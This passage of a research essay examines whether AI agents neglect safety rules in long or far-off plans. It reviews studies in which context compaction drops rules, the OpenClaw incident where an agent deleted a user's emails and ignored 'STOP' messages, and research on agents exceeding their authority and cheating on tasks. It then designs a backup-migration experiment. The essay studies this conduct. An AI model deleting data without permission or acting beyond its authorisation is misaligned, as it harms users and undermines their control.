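An experiment with the database migration could vary nearness and urgency separately. Suppose the backup takes three hours and the migration takes one. The agent writes a script that will run automatically, either tomorrow or in a year, and the company can take the database offline for either eight hours or three.

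| | Eight hours offline | Three hours offline |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | Near, with enough time | Near, with too little time |
| In a year | Distant, with enough time | Distant, with too little time |

If urgency leads agents to break the rule, they should drop the backup more often when they have three hours, whichever date the prompt gives. If nearness matters by itself, the date should affect how often they drop it even when they have eight hours. The agents would need a permitted alternative, such as asking for more time offline, so that following the rule doesn't guarantee failure. They should also have to estimate how long each step takes. Otherwise, an agent that keeps the backup in a three-hour slot could look careful when it just failed to notice that the work doesn't fit.

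## Agents given long or far-off plans

Researchers often warn that agents neglect safety rules in "long-horizon" tasks, a term that usually refers to the length of the run, not a distant start date. Agents do break more rules in long runs. The best-established cause is that software shortens an agent's history as it grows and can remove the rule in the process, which has nothing to do with construal. Whether a distant start date has any effect is unknown. Two limited searches of preprints found no experiment that varies only the start date of an agent's plan.

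### How a rule disappears

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's instructions, commands and results all have to fit into it. When the window is nearly full, the program running the agent usually has the model summarise its work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule that isn't stored anywhere else, the agent continues without that rule.

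The best-known example is from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway, and continued after Yue wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Yue described the incident in posts on X, one of which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces. Yue wrote that the same routine had worked on a small test inbox, but that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

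The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also gives this explanation as Yue's own account. It may be incomplete, because a lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. In a later post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue reported deleting every "be proactive" instruction found in the agent's files, but possibly missing one. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent also told Yue that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because Yue's question had just restated the rule.

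*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, which happened at about 100,000 tokens. It then received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions, and deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule (8%).

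The word "continue" may have encouraged the deletions, since the agent received it only after compaction. In a cleaner comparison, Wang and colleagues used the same summaries and inboxes but repeated the rule in the "continue" message. The agent then deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. The remaining deletions suggest that summaries can cause other problems too. In one published session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

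### A missing rule or a long history?

A long run could weaken a rule's effect even without compaction, by putting more text between the rule and the decision. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect of compaction separately from that of length. Agents received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did unrelated work, and then got a request that would break the rule. Across seven models and nine tasks, they never broke it with the full history in view, but broke it in 30% of runs after compaction.

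Chen examined one model, GLM-5.1, more closely. It never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when it had a summary that left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. So the missing rule caused the violations. But 5,900 tokens is a short history for an agent, so length could still have an effect in much longer runs.

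Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so compaction seems mostly to return agents to what they would have done without the rule. Chen also asked for very short summaries, which makes losing the rule more likely. In a separate test, cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%.

Across 1,200 runs, *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied urgency, the presence of the rule and the opportunity to break it. The table shows how often agents broke the rule, averaged over both levels of urgency.

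| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Summary omits the rule | 0% | 55.0% |
| Full history with the rule | 0% | 9.3% |

Urgency raised the overall rate by only 3.2 percentage points. In four further scenarios, agents never broke the rule when a summary included it, but broke it in 87% of runs when the summary omitted it. The researchers removed the rule on purpose, so these figures measure what agents do once a rule is gone, not how often compaction removes one.

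Agents may also become less likely to follow rules that are still in the history. Chen cites a study by Gamage (2026), who found that as conversations get longer, agents increasingly break rules against doing something but keep following rules that require an action. If so, agents might break "delete nothing until the backup has been checked" sooner than "make a backup and check it", although the two rules require nearly the same thing.

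### How often summaries lose rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested compaction on realistic tasks that can take hours. In one, an agent had to rebuild an existing program and was forbidden to copy it, use the internet or base its code on the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the agents had been told to preserve constraints when summarising.

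Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some of the increase over successive summaries may reflect this difference between models, because models that compact more often contribute more of the late summaries. But Chen also found that losses build up, with violations rising from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

Agents in these tasks started cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain why they started. Cheating could even cause rules to be lost, if an agent that is already breaking a rule is less likely to include it in its summary.

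Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with only 17% of rules surviving on average. They mostly tested smaller open models, and they inserted many of the rules into histories assembled from separate conversations. In one set of histories, the best open model kept fewer rules as length increased, from about 90% at 10,000 tokens to 36% at 100,000. Calling a rule "an important constraint" raised that model's rate from 24% to 38%.

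In these experiments, agents keep the goal but lose the instructions about how to pursue it, which resembles what construal-level theory predicts for distant plans. However, none of the experiments varied a plan's date. The instructions may be lost because a summary has to be short and the agent can usually continue its task without them. If an agent's plan for next year mentions the new database but not the backup, brevity could therefore explain the omission just as well as distance could.

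The two causes can also be hard to separate. A company that plans a migration a year ahead has to store the plan and hand it to another agent later, probably as a summary. The backup rule could then be lost in the handover, even if the original agent had planned for both dates with equal care.

Storing the rule separately prevents most of these losses without changing how the model handles time. When Chen reinserted the rule after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, agents stopped breaking it. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect rules from users' messages and append them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules, and the main model's answers then complied with them 93% to 96% of the time.

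### Exceeding authority on short tasks

SmarterArticles discusses Yue's inbox alongside the widely quoted figure that agents exceed their authority about one time in five. The figure comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. They state that their tasks are relatively short and don't represent long-horizon work. Each run had a limit of five minutes.

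The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised, and built 286 tasks from them. In one, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the answer, but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. The user had never forbidden this, so an agent can exceed its authority without breaking an explicit rule.

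Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. They exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. The tasks were designed around situations in which agents had misbehaved before, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

Agents exceeded their authority about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). Those that consulted the user before finishing exceeded it in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Asking may have prevented some violations, but more cautious agents might both ask more and overstep less.

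The study shows that agents overstep even when they have had little time to lose track of their instructions. Any comparison of long and short runs therefore needs a baseline from the short ones. It must also account for longer runs offering more opportunities to break a rule, as in *PropensityBench*.

### An experiment that varies only the start date

The closest experiment is by Su and colleagues, who kept a conversation about an appointment the same but changed the current date. It tested whether models update an old plan once its date has passed, not whether they follow rules when planning further ahead.

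The database migration could provide the missing test. As in the proposed test of nearness and urgency, the agent writes a script for either tomorrow or next year, but now only half of the prompts contain the backup rule. Everything else stays the same:

| Feature | What every prompt says |
|---|---|
| Current date | The date is stated in the prompt |
| Later review | Nobody will read or change the script before it runs |
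| Reversibility | The migration deletes the old records, so only a backup can undo a failure |
| Available time | The work takes four hours, and the database can be offline for eight |
| Urgency | No prompt contains words such as "urgent" or "immediately" |
| Conditions on the day | The software, records and storage will be as described |

Stating the current date in the prompt reduced errors in tests by Su and colleagues. Models mistook a past appointment for an upcoming one in 71 of 118 cases when they could look up the date, but in only 28 when the prompt supplied it.

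The prompts without the rule show how often agents skip the backup by default. Suppose that agents given the rule skip the backup in 20% of scripts for tomorrow and 25% of scripts for next year. If agents without the rule skip it in 60% of scripts for both dates, the rule lowers the skip rate by 40 percentage points for tomorrow but only 35 for next year, so distance has weakened the rule. If the rates without the rule are instead 60% and 65%, the rule lowers the skip rate by 40 points for both dates, so distance has made agents less careful in general without weakening the rule.

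The experiment also needs neutral rewordings, such as "the company is moving its records" instead of "the company will transfer its records". In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's apparent preferences. The models they tested are now old, but the problem could affect any comparison of two prompts. As in FRAGILE, an effect of the date counts only if it exceeds the paraphrase baseline.

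Oh and Demberg also found that the original experiment had distributed the characters unevenly between the two labels, so a model that merely favoured one label could appear to hold a moral view. In the migration test, every wording should therefore appear equally often with each date. The date should also appear in several forms, such as "next year", "in twelve months" and an exact calendar date.

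### What to measure

The experimenter should record whether the agent's plan mentions the backup, whether its script makes and checks it, and how concrete the plan is.

The experimenter can check the script by running it immediately on a copy of the database, with the computer's clock set to the stated date. A program then checks whether the script restored and tested a backup before changing any records. This is more reliable than asking another model to judge. In ShellBench, which tests agents on office tasks, an AI judge graded 40 pieces of work repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026).

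Concreteness is harder to measure, because a backup procedure is itself a concrete detail and would raise a plan's score on its own. The experimenter should remove the dates and everything about the backup before people or a program score the rest of the text.

If agents skip the backup more often in scripts meant to run next year, but their plans for both dates are equally concrete, construal is an unlikely cause. If the plans for next year are also more abstract, the result fits construal-level theory but doesn't prove it, because the date could have affected the plan's wording and the script separately. The experimenter could then ask for equally detailed plans for both dates and see whether the difference in backups disappears.

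### How many runs the test needs

A violation rate of 20% is a reasonable starting point, as it is close to the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose the experimenter wants to detect an increase from 20% for tomorrow to 25% for next year. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs at each date is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

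= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090.

That covers only the prompts with the rule. Testing whether a more distant date weakens the rule's effect also requires runs without the rule, which add more random variation. If agents skip the backup in 60% of the runs without the rule at both dates, detecting a five-point difference in the rule's effect takes about 2,600 runs in each of the four conditions.

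The test would be even harder if violations were rare. Detecting an increase from 2% to 2.5%, also an increase of a quarter, would take about 13,800 runs at each date. Violations could be this rare in the migration example. Ying and colleagues tested a similar scenario, in which agents moved a dataset and could delete the snapshot needed to recover it. Three of the five models never broke the rule, even though the summary left it out in half of the runs. A small pilot could show whether the backup is inconvenient enough for agents to skip it sometimes.

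The 1,090 runs also have to be independent, so the experimenter can't simply run one scenario 1,090 times. Those runs would all share the same records, tools and temptations, so they would measure the effect of the date very precisely in that scenario but provide little evidence about its effect in others. If the model's answers had little randomness, many of the runs could even be nearly identical.

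In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, violation rates ranged from 2% to 39% across six scenarios. Using the same scenarios for both dates controls for these differences, but the date may still matter more in some scenarios than in others. Chen found a large variation of this kind in the effect of compaction, which raised violations by 67 percentage points for a rule about language and not at all for a rule about disclosing personal data.

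Let *k* be the number of scenarios, *m* the number of runs of each scenario at each date, and *τ* the standard deviation of the date's effect across scenarios. The standard error of the average effect is then

SE = √[*τ*²/*k* + 0.3475/(*k* × *m*)],

where 0.3475 is the sum in brackets from the calculation above. More runs of the same scenarios shrink only the second term. The table assumes that *τ* is 10 percentage points and keeps the total at 1,090 runs per date.

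| Scenarios | Runs of each scenario per date | Chance of detecting the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 109 | about 28% |
| 109 | 10 | about 69% |
| 1,090 | 1 | about 79% |

With fewer than 32 scenarios, no number of repeats would raise the chance to 80%. About 140 scenarios with ten runs each per date would be enough. The experimenter could create them by varying the kind of data, the industry and the safety rule, much as Zhang and colleagues turned 44 cases into 286 tasks. Variants of the same case resemble one another, so the analysis should group them instead of counting each as entirely new evidence.
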